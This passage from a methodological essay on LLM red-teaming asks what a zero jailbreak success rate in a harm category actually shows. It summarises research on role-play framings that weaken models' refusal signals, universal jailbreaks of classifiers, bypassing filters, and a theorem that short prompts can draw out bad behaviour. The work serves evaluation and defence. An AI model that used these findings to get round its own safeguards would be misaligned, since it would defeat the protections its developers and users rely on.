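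Some searches cannot use a larger budget. With the target's randomness turned off, a search through eight templates is exhausted after eight calls, so its ASR at 100 calls is the same as at eight. A fixed list also misses attacks developed after it was compiled, such as one that He and colleagues built from components that had done well in their comparison. That attack succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls.

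### An attacker weaker than its target

When a language model writes the attacks, d depends on how capable that model is. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so they would not refuse to attack, and ran them against 29 targets. Each pair used up to four published attacks on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request.

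Capability was measured with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. Attack success against targets declined gradually as their scores approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, and dropped sharply above it.

To model this, they define the capability gap δ as logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The success rate then follows a straight line on the same scale:

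logit(ASR) = k × δ + b

The median values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. For an attacker that scores 62%, the line gives these success rates per request. The last column shows how often a category with 40 independent requests would have zero successes at that rate.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR per request | Chance of zero successes on 40 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 31% | Under 0.1% |
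| 75% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 85% | 5.0% | 13% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 39% |

A tester who keeps the same attacker model while the targets improve will see more and more zeros, even if a stronger attacker would still succeed. In the main comparison by He and colleagues, all the attacks written by language models used a model with only 7 billion parameters, which may partly explain their low success rates on the gpt-oss models.

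The line is a rough guide for any single target. Panfilov and colleagues left four early Llama models out of the fit for targets because they were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. MMLU-Pro also measures attacking skill only indirectly. Attack success correlated more closely with scores on the test's social-science questions than with scores on its science and engineering questions, and Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion may be part of the reason.

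They also predict that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. The UK AI Security Institute has found little sign that capability by itself protects a model. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes robustness mainly to the effort developers put into safeguards.

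The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Panfilov and colleagues used automated attackers of known capability and gave all the targets the same safety instructions, while the competition had people attack models with very different safeguards. The four outliers that Panfilov and colleagues found also fit the institute's explanation. On the narrower question of whether human testers still succeed, the institute's record so far counts against the prediction, although some systems now take testers much longer to break.

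### Expert hours

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported the institute's latest published time in 2026: its testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The testers broke the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known vulnerability. Breaking the later system's safeguards took them more than 7 hours, and they had to develop a new universal jailbreak.

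A one-hour test would very probably have broken the earlier system and produced a zero for the later one. If testers find a weakness at a constant rate, taking 7 hours on average, one hour gives a d of only 13%, and reaching 90% takes about 16 hours. These times are for specialists. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer, so d would be lower for less experienced testers who got a zero in the same number of hours.

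Anthropic put far more effort into testing its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week, and 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

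If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would be a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The zero from the earlier test is therefore compatible with a system no stronger than the one that was broken in the public test. The comparison is loose, because the two tests used different versions of the system and different rules, and the earlier version refused many more harmless requests. Adding up hours also overstates the effort. If a hundred people each spend their first ten hours on the same familiar ideas, the total is 1,000 hours, but they have not tried a hundred times as many ideas as one person.

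Anthropic described its successor system in January 2026. In about 1,700 hours of testing, testers found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The following month, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including Anthropic's classifiers. Hours of human testing are a poor guide to what such a program can find, because it can make more attempts in a day than a team of testers could in months.

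### When to stop searching

A tester with a limited budget has to stop at some point, but a category with no successes has no obvious stopping point. A rule that ends the test once the estimate is stable can end it too early, because the estimate stays at zero from the first attempt until an attack succeeds. Stopping once the exact confidence interval is narrow enough avoids this problem, but only for the framings being tested.

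Testers can also track partial successes, such as the near misses on the MLCommons scales. They sort these into kinds, for example by which part of the request the target answered, and plot the number of kinds seen so far against the number of attempts. If the curve is still rising, the search is still uncovering new behaviour and it is too soon to stop.

Good–Turing estimation gives the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind of near miss. This is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of attempts. Suppose the 700 near misses from 2,000 attempts in one version of Category A fall into 30 kinds, 12 of which appeared only once. The estimate is 12/2,000, or 0.6%, which means about one new kind in every 170 attempts.

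Software testers use the same idea to decide when to stop looking for bugs. In *fuzzing*, a program feeds large numbers of generated inputs to software and checks for crashes. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) defines the *residual risk* after a run that has found no bugs as the probability that the next input reveals the first one. Because there are no bugs to count, the paper uses the probability that the next input reaches new code as an upper bound. Inputs reach new code much more often than they reveal bugs, so the tester has data to estimate this bound.

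Good–Turing estimation works well for this if the inputs are independent random draws. But many fuzzers save any input that reaches new code and build later inputs from it, much as an adaptive search builds on partial answers. The chance of finding a particular bug then rises during the run, and estimates that ignore this rise are too low. Böhme and colleagues call this problem *adaptive bias*. They found that an engineer who relied on the ordinary estimators might stop orders of magnitude too early, and they developed new estimators to correct for the bias.

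The warning about adaptive bias also applies to language models. An adaptive search that has just found its first partial answers may be much closer to success than its earlier failures suggest, so the tester should not extrapolate from the early attempts. A new kind of partial success late in the search is a good reason to keep searching.

The upper bound is harder to transfer to language models. Software has a definite set of branches, and a tool can record which of them an input reached, but language models have no agreed list of behaviours. The estimate therefore depends on how finely the tester sorts the partial successes. If the tester merges the 12 rare kinds into larger groups, the 0.6% could fall to zero without any change in the responses. The bound also holds only if the tester counts a full success as a new kind and the rare kinds already seen are a fair guide to how likely a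 full success is. A target that refuses flatly until one framing gets a complete answer would produce no partial successes to warn the tester.

Residual risk also describes only what would happen if the same search continued. For Category A, the curve might level off because more attempts with the same ten framings would find nothing new, then rise again when the tester tries an eleventh.

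## What could make a category resist every framing

To claim that Category A's zero is structural, a tester has to identify what causes the attacks to fail and explain why new wording would not get around it. If the tester is right, removing that cause would let attacks succeed.

An attempt succeeds only if the target understands the framed request, answers instead of refusing, gives help that works, and gets the answer past any filters. Call the chances of these four steps u, a, k and m, each on the condition that the earlier steps went the attacker's way. The success rate is then

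θ = u × a × k × m

Any one of the four factors can make the whole category score zero if it is close to zero itself, and the other three can't be inferred from that score. If k is close to zero because the target lacks the knowledge, 2,000 failed attacks are no evidence that it refuses reliably.

Missing knowledge lowers k, an added filter lowers m, and a failure to understand lowers u. The chance of an answer, a, can be low either because the target recognises the harmful goal or because it refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak.

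### Missing knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their filter starts from a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on such subjects. The stricter version drops any document with at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

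They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the original questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, though their general knowledge was intact.

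O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. This is stronger evidence about untried framings than any number of failed prompts. A framing changes only the prompt, so if training on the subject can't restore the knowledge, a fictional scene is unlikely to. The resistance still has a limit, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more, and that good training data may be harder to get than computing power.

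Missing knowledge no longer stops an attack when the attacker supplies the facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with a particular research abstract at hand, but not without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. A zero due to missing knowledge therefore depends on what else the model can read, and might not hold if the model is connected to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harm might then be limited, since an attacker with access to the search engine could use it without the model.

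Missing knowledge is a plausible explanation for only some categories. Helping with a weapon takes precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but writing abusive messages doesn't. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests.

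The study's models had no training in following or refusing instructions, so it shows how models behave when they lack knowledge, without refusals obscuring the result. In a refusal evaluation, the clearest sign of ignorance is a target that tries to help but gets the substance wrong. If the target refuses every time, the tester can't tell whether it had the knowledge to help.

The reason a model gives for refusing is a poor guide to whether it could have answered. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 responses from 16 models to requests in 14 harm categories. They sorted the refusals by whether the wording cited a lack of ability, the provider's rules, ethics, or no reason. Most models mainly gave ethical reasons, but a model can object on ethical grounds whether or not it knows the answer.

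### Recognising the harmful goal

Readers of a safety table are most likely to think that the target model recognises what the user is after, however the request is worded, and refuses for that reason. Research on the internal workings of models supports the claim that models recognise the intent better than the claim that this recognition causes the refusal.

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every token. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden states at two positions in three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The positions were the last token of the user's request and the last of the fixed formatting tokens between every request and the response.

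At the end of the request, the states grouped by harmfulness. The states for harmful requests that the model answered looked more like those for refused harmful requests than those for harmless ones. Just before the response, the states grouped by whether the model would refuse, and the same harmful requests looked like harmless requests that the model had answered. When Zhao and colleagues removed the formatting tokens, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and by smaller amounts for the other two models.

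Researchers can subtract a model's average state for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones to get a *direction*, then add that direction to the model's states to see what changes. Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered no. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, but adding the refusal direction tended to leave it at no, so the refusal direction did not make the request register as harmful.

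An attacker can exploit this separation because a target can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place. Training a model to accept harmful requests had a similar effect.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed the two signals through one type of framing. They paired each harmful request with a benign twin, put both into the same role-play framing, and took the difference between the average states for the harmful and the benign requests. If **r** is this difference for plain requests and **d** is the difference under role-play, their score is

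(**d** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**)

A score of 1 means the framing leaves the signal at full strength, and a score near 0 means the framing removes almost all of it. The score was calculated separately over the tokens of the request and the tokens that introduce the response.

| | Score at the request | Score where the response begins |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play removed the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
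| The refusal survived | – | 0.26–0.30 |

Role-play cut refusal rates in four open-weight models from a range of 41% to 99.4% down to 10.4% or less. The table covers the three models with enough remaining refusals to compare. When the refusal disappeared, most of the signal remained at the request, but little remained at the start of the response.

The bottom row is the most relevant to a category with no successful attacks. Even when the target still refused, the signal at the start of the response had lost about 70% of its strength. The target could therefore refuse every request in a category even though the framings had removed most of the signal behind those refusals. These are group averages, so they don't give a threshold below which a particular request will succeed.

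To test whether the states affect refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues edited them directly. Restoring the lost difference brought refusals back, to 100% in some settings, and removing it from plain harmful requests made the models stop refusing up to 96.8% of the time. Other differences between the prompts could have contributed to the scores. For every model except Gemma, the plain prompts included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma had no system message in either case and showed the same pattern.

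A model can also fail to recognize that a request is harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks work by suppressing either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction, depending on the class of attack. The paper proposes a training method that links the two directions, so that a request that registers as harmful also triggers a refusal. If that link held under new attacks, it would be good evidence for a barrier of this kind, although an attack that hides the harm from the model would still get around it.

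Some evidence bears on whether such a barrier could protect one category and not another. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness directions varied between types of risk, while the refusal directions were more alike. A target could therefore be better at detecting weapons requests than fraud requests. But if refusals in both categories depend on a similar signal, a framing that suppresses it for Category B is likely to weaken it for Category A as well.

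Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, reached a compatible result by studying the behaviour of 79 models. They placed each model on a map based on its responses to a set of prompts, then predicted its attack success rate from the rates of its neighbours. A map built from prompts in one harm category also predicted success rates in the others, and a map built from harmless prompts did so about as well as one built from a typical harmful category. They conclude that the map captures a model's general behaviour more than weaknesses in particular categories. One category can still be harder to attack than another on every model, but a tester who attributes Category A's zero to something special about that category should be able to say what that is.

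### A filter on one category

A developer can add a filter that blocks prompts or responses about weapons but not fraud. Category A's zero may then come from the filter, even if the model itself often complies. Suppose the model gives harmful help in 5% of framed attempts and the filter misses one harmful response in 1,000. If these events are independent, the attack success rate is one in 20,000, and 2,000 attempts would produce no successes about 90% of the time. Without the filter, the same attempts would produce about 100 successes.

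A filter can miss far more harmful responses under some framings than its average miss rate suggests. If an attacker finds a framing in which the filter misses half of them, the success rate rises to 2.5%. Filters are trained models too, and people can sometimes get past them, as the public test of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers showed.

Published results often make it hard to tell whether a safety filter, rather than the model, stopped an attack. Li and colleagues report that a filter blocked 2% of their requests before the model could answer. If the 14 categories were of equal size and all the blocks fell in one of them, the filter would have blocked 28% of that category's requests. Helm and colleagues count blocked requests and empty responses as refusals, so readers cannot tell from their success rates which part of the system stopped an attack. Logging blocks separately takes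 little effort and avoids the problem.

### Refusing the framing, or failing to follow it

An experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues shows how a tester could mistake a refusal of the framing for a barrier against harm. They shifted the models' internal states towards those produced by a prompt without the fictional scenario, and harmful compliance fell in all four models. But refusals of the benign twins rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. A tester who looked only at the harmful requests would have concluded that the models had become safer, even though much of the change in Gemma was a refusal to engage with the framing.

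A target that doesn't understand a request usually responds differently. It answers some other question or only decodes the text, as in the translations that Nguyen and colleagues found. Upgrading to a more capable model could remove this obstacle and raise the category's attack success rate without any change to the safeguards.

### Which causes are structural

The word "structural" fits best when the model lacks the relevant knowledge and nobody supplies it. An added filter can also count as structural if it responds to meaning rather than particular wordings. However, the filter is part of the deployed service, so a copy of the model without it lacks that protection.

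A category could resist every framing if the model recognized the harmful goal under any wording and always refused as a result. In the open-weight models that researchers have examined, either step can fail. A much more capable model may do better, but its developer would have to show this with more evidence than a count of zero successful attacks.

If the target refuses a request because of its framing, the resistance is not structural, because a different framing might work. The same is true if the target fails to understand the request, since it may understand the next version.

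### Tests that separate the causes

The table lists what a tester should expect if a single cause were responsible for the zero.

| Test | Knowledge missing | Harmful goal recognised | Category filter | Framing refused | Request not understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign twins in the same framing | Useful answers | Useful answers | Useful answers, unless the filter blocks the whole topic | Refusals | Wrong or irrelevant answers |
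| Same attempts without the added filter | Still zero | Still zero | Successes appear | Still zero | Still zero |
| Comprehension check | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, or refuses the check | Fails |
| New framings held back until the end | Still zero | Still zero | Still zero, if the filter reads meaning | Successes possible | Successes possible |
| Closeness to complying | Attempts to help, with wrong content | Refusal signal stays strong | Harmful drafts behind the filter | Flat refusals, also for benign twins | Neither refusal nor progress |

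Benign twins are the most informative test for an outside tester, who usually can't switch off the filter or look inside the model. The tester should send each twin plainly and in the framing. If the target refuses the plain twin, it is avoiding the topic. If it answers the plain twin but refuses the framed one, the framing is the likely cause. If it answers both and refuses only the harmful request, it is responding to the harmful goal, or at least to something in the request that the twin lacks.

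Suppose the tester does this for Category A and finds that the target answers the framed twins in six of the ten framings, refuses them in three, and garbles them in one. Only the six framings it answered, with 1,200 attempts between them, tested how the target responds to harm. If those attempts are independent, the upper bound on the success rate rises from 0.15% to 0.25%. If each framing counts as one observation instead, the upper bound on the share of framings that work rises from 26% to 39%. An attacker who used the other four framings would also fail, but those 800 failures are not evidence of how the target responds to harm.

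Each benign twin has to closely match its harmful counterpart. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote their twins by hand, without independent validation, and later found that two were faulty, including one that was still harmful. A twin that is much easier than its harmful counterpart can also make the target's understanding look better than it is. A comprehension check can therefore require more than a fluent reply, for example the correct answer to an equally difficult harmless task in the same framing.

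A developer can easily remove the filter from the test, but anyone else usually can't. If no attack succeeds against the model alone either, the tester has evidence of two barriers. Multiplying their failure rates would be wrong, though, because a framing that disguises a request well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter.

Before using the held-back framings, the tester writes down which cause they think is responsible and predicts whether it will stop them. These framings are most useful if they come from people who have not seen the earlier responses and if they differ in kind from the first ten. If the tester tries them early and then revises the explanation to fit the results, they no longer test it. Ten held-back framings without a success only lower the upper bound on the share of framings that work from 26% to 14%, even if all 20 are a random sample. A single success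 is much more informative because it refutes the claim that the cause holds under every framing.

Testers who have only the model's responses can ask a judge to grade how close each one comes to complying. With access to token probabilities, they can also estimate the probability of a harmful response. With access to the model's internal states, they can use the score developed by Chowdhury and colleagues to measure how much of the refusal signal remains under each framing. Category A has no successful attacks to calibrate against, so testers would have to learn from another category what a dangerously low score looks like.

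Because refusals can hide missing knowledge, a developer also needs to test a copy of the model without its refusal training. If the copy gives working help in Category A, the model has the knowledge, and the refusals or the filter are stopping the attacks. If the copy readily complies but gets the substance wrong, missing knowledge is the better explanation. This test needs a judge that scores whether the help would work.

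### Topic or thing asked for

A target that seems to resist an entire category might be refusing the topic itself or particular requests within it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) offers the most direct evidence. It mainly studies a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, is turned down, and then asks for less.

In one part of the study, Jordan collected requests from public benchmarks that six production models sometimes refused, meaning that four fresh replies included both a refusal and a non-refusal. Most of the requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send. For 265 pairs of a model and a request for something usable, Jordan also had a version rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The model answered the rewritten request all four times in 263 of the 265 cases.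 If the rewriting had made no difference, chance would have produced about 29 such cases.

In these cases the topic did not cause the refusal. None of the six models complied significantly more often with a benchmark request after first refusing a larger version of it than when asked directly.

The rewritten requests are not successful jailbreaks, because a framing keeps the harmful goal and these rewrites ask for an explanation instead of usable content. A target that refuses the instructions and gives the explanation may be doing what its developer intended, and many judges would count the explanation as harmless. The result suggests that Category A's zero may depend heavily on what the 40 requests ask for. A set of only requests for instructions gives little information about how the target handles requests for analysis or background in the same category, some of which could still help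 an attacker.

The result has limited reach because the study rewrote only borderline requests, which the models refused only some of the time. Such requests made up between 1.9% and 15% of each model's refusals, and the study did not test rewrites of the requests that models refused more firmly. None of the rewritten requests came from the benchmarks' clearly harmful tier, where a category like weapons would mostly fall.

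Jordan also did not run a paraphrase control, which would change a request's wording but still ask for usable content. Without one, it isn't clear whether the models were reacting to phrases such as "write a script" or to what the answer would let someone do. If they were reacting to the phrases, a framing that avoids them might get the same content. Only the second explanation would support a claim of structural robustness, because rephrasing should then matter much less.

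### A theoretical limit on training alone

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument that training can't produce a barrier against every prompt. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved part before the model has read any prompt. Safety training makes α small. But a prompt changes the weights, because the model adapts to the text it has been given. After a prompt s, the odds that the next sentence comes from the badly behaved part are

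[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Text that is typical of P₋ and unusual for P₊ raises these odds. If the two parts are different enough, each further sentence of such text multiplies the odds by at least e^β on average, where β measures that difference. The odds grow exponentially with prompt length, so they soon become large even if α is tiny.

In experiments with the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated that ln(1/α) was between 18 and 30 and that β was between 5 and 20. With ln(1/α) = 18, the badly behaved part starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. If β is 5, each sentence multiplies its odds by about 148, and after four sentences it has a weight of around 88%. The theorem itself guarantees a prompt that brings the average behaviour to within ε of the badly behaved part's worst guaranteed level, with a length in sentences of

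(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

For ln(1/α) = 30, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about seven sentences. Making α ten times smaller adds less than half a sentence. A target can therefore look extremely safe when a tester samples its responses to ordinary prompts and still comply after a few well-chosen sentences.

The theorem by Wolf and colleagues requires more than a positive probability of the behaviour, although they summarise it as covering any behaviour that has one. The model must split into two parts that stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets, and the badly behaved part must stay bad after any prompt. The attacker must be free to write a long enough prompt, and the model's weights must stay fixed. Behaviour is also scored one sentence at a time in the theorem, while useful help with a complex task may take pages.

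Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model to check these assumptions, so Wolf and colleagues used a substitute: a copy of Llama 2 13B that they had trained to behave badly. Prompts written by that copy changed the original model's behaviour within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. The behaviours were attitudes, such as disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, which require no special knowledge.

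The theorem has little practical force when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The proof builds its prompt from text that the badly behaved part would produce. If that part consists of working instructions for a weapon, the prompt would contain such instructions, and an attacker who could write it would not need the model. This matches the experiment in which the filtered models answered well only when they were given the relevant abstract. A broader badly behaved part, such as a general willingness to help with anything, might be easier to bring out with text from other subjects, but the model could still provide only what it had learned.

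A filter outside the model is not part of P, so the theorem does not apply to the combined system. It does cover one simple safeguard of this kind, which draws n responses and returns the best-behaved one. This adds only ln(n)/β to the length of the prompt needed, or about 1.4 sentences for n = 1,000 and β = 5, because a strong enough prompt makes all 1,000 responses bad. A filter that can return nothing avoids this problem, but only for the bad responses it detects. Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that control the model while it is running.

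If the assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a structural zero that rests on training alone in a model that has the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues added a share of requests with a rate of exactly zero to their statistical model, but this does not get around the theorem, because that rate applies only to the framings in the test. However, the theorem proves only that a successful prompt exists, and an attacker still has to find it. A target whose weak prompts are very hard to find could produce zeros for a long time, and a tester could judge how informative those zeros are only by the strength of the search.

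## Comparing harm categories when some show zero

A safety table might show 0% attack success for weapons and 15% for fraud. A reader can conclude that the target defends better against weapons requests only if the tester measured both categories in comparable ways and the difference is too large to be chance.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. *Conceptual coherence* requires the underlying quantities to be comparable. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be unfair however many patients it included. *Measurement validity* requires each rate to accurately measure the quantity it stands for, so the requests have to represent the category and the judge has to apply the intended definition of success.

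Categories in the same evaluation share a target and usually a judge, but each needs its own requests. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers have no principled way to make requests equally difficult across categories, so one category may get much harder requests than another. The comparison is clearly coherent if the tester samples requests from what users actually send. A difference then means that users get harmful responses at a higher rate in one category, though it doesn't mean that the target is more vulnerable there in any absolute sense. Most testers write their own requests, so the rates depend partly on which requests they wrote.

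### A high rate from harmless requests

In a 2024 comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in a category called "Political Activities" succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI's policy prohibited such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the category's ten requests against the policy and found that complying with one would clearly break it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Most of the requests gave no details of a campaign and asked whether the model *could* do something, such as help build a lobbying system, so a model could answer "yes, tell me more" without doing any lobbying.

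In the reviewed answers, Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly broke the policy. Testing only that request would have given the category an attack success rate of zero. The high rate came from requests that a well-behaved model has little reason to refuse.

A category's zero can look more impressive than it is when its requests ask for a different kind of help than those in other categories. Suppose the weapons requests all ask for working instructions, while the fraud requests ask how scams operate. The target model may treat both subjects identically, refusing to give instructions but providing explanations, and still show zero attack success on weapons and a high rate on fraud.

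### What has to match

| Feature | A mismatch that could leave only one category at zero |
|---|---|
| Blatancy of the requests | One category asks for instructions, the other for general advice |
| Framings | One category gets only framings the developer has trained against |
| Attempts per request | One category gets 5, the other 50 |
| Judge | The judge misses most successes in one category |
| Success rule | One category requires help that works, the other only a response that isn't a refusal |

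The number of attempts is the easiest of these to equalize, but an automated search can make it unequal by trying more often where it has already made progress. Category B had six vulnerable requests with a success rate of 20%. If each attempt on those requests had a 20% chance of success, making only one attempt per request would have failed on all six 26% of the time, leaving Category B at zero as well. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks, and they recommend using the same number of responses for everything being compared.

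The same judge may miss more successes in some harm categories than in others. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same responses from two Llama models and compared the judges' verdicts with one annotator's labels for 1,040 of those responses. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the annotator found for Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were answers to misinformation requests, such as writing fake news. OpenAI's moderation tool, which has no misinformation category, missed 35 successes across the two models, and 23 of them were answers to misinformation requests.

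The moderation tool also flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses that the annotator considered harmless. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool scores only the response, so it can flag a refusal for mentioning a bomb. A tester relying on it could report too low a rate for misinformation and too high a rate for weapons.

Success rules can match across harm categories without using identical wording. Under Wan and colleagues' annotation rule, a response to a weapons or hacking request counts as a success if it gives steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. A fake news story counts only if it is plausible enough to cause harm. Treating the two harms differently may be sensible, but it sets a higher bar for misinformation. A zero for misinformation could mean that the target wrote many unconvincing stories, while a zero for weapons would mean that it never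 gave steps.

### Designing categories to match

Testers can write requests for each category using a common severity scale. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) did this with 1,250 short prompts covering four harm categories and four severity levels, from safe to high. They sent each prompt once to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, with filters off and no jailbreak framing. Human annotators then rated prompts and responses separately on the same scale. For each category, the study reports *persistence*, the share of harmful prompts that drew a response harmful in the same category.

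They repeated the exercise with 600 public prompts and six models, this time with GPT-5 rating both prompts and responses.

| Category | Persistence, purpose-written prompts | Persistence, public prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Self-harm | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| Sexual | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| Violence | 8.3% | 20.6% |

Sexual content came first both times. Self-harm fell from second to last, and violence rose from third to second. Models, prompts and raters all changed between the two exercises, so the table can't show which change altered the order. Hu and colleagues note that some answers rated as violent in the public set were accurate historical or educational content.

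The public self-harm figure is 3 harmful responses out of 132, from six models that each answered the same 22 prompts. At most three models produced those responses, so a table with one row per model would show at least three zeros for self-harm, even though the category ranked second on the other set of prompts.

Even the purpose-written prompts differed in severity between categories. Of the harmful sexual prompts, 57% were at the highest severity level, compared with 29% of the harmful hate prompts. If models respond differently to severe prompts, part of the gap between the two categories comes from this difference. A closer comparison would be between high-severity sexual prompts and high-severity hate prompts.

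Another approach is to estimate difficulty from the results. *Item response theory*, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers, gives every question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. For a model with resistance *r*, the chance of a safe response to a request is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(r − b)))

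*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimates these values from many models' responses to a suite of safety benchmarks. The method can show that a model did better on a set of requests than its general resistance would predict, but not whether a category is well defended. If every developer trains hard against weapons requests, models will respond to them safely, and the method will rate those requests as easy to resist. Adjusting for difficulty then removes the difference the tester wanted to measure. If no model complies with a request, the data also put no limit on how easy that request is to resist, so the estimate comes from the prior.

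### Eleven hazards before and after attack

For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on each hazard, with plain requests and under eleven attacks. Their *resilience gap* is the safe-response rate for plain requests minus the rate under attack, so a positive gap means the attacks made the models less safe.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Gap (points) |
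|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual Property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual Content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The two hazards with the lowest rates for plain requests had the largest gaps. Maple and colleagues explain that models refuse these requests when stated plainly but fail to recognize them when an attack disguises them. The hazards that models refuse most often therefore have the most refusals to bypass.

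That reading is plausible, but the pattern would also arise if it were wrong. Under attack, all eleven hazards had rates between 14.78% and 22.66%. If every hazard ends up at about the same rate, those that start lowest must rise furthest. The judge could have helped level the rates, because it wrongly flags some safe responses. If it flagged 15% of the safe responses under attack, even a hazard with no real successes would show a rate of 15%.

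Maple and colleagues caution that the gap is an absolute difference, so hazards with high rates for plain requests have less room to rise, and that the requests are not a random sample of each hazard. They sent about 12,000 candidate requests to twelve models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. Within each hazard, they ranked these by how many models had responded safely, took the top 75, and had two reviewers pick 24.

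Screening excluded any request that all twelve models refused, so the benchmark left out the requests most likely to produce zeros. Each chosen request had an unsafe rate of at least 2 in 12, or 16.7%, during screening. When the benchmark gave the same requests to a new set of eight models, the plain Violent Crimes requests had an unsafe rate of only 1.56%. The eight models may be safer than the twelve used in screening, or some of the unsafe verdicts in screening may have been flukes or judge errors.

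We can also use the published percentages to find some zeros that the table doesn't show. With 24 requests and eight models, each hazard had 192 responses to plain requests. The 1.56% rate for Violent Crimes is therefore three unsafe responses, which came from at most three models, so at least five of the eight had none. Indiscriminate Weapons had seven unsafe responses, so at least one model had none. For a single model, zero in 24 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 11.7%.

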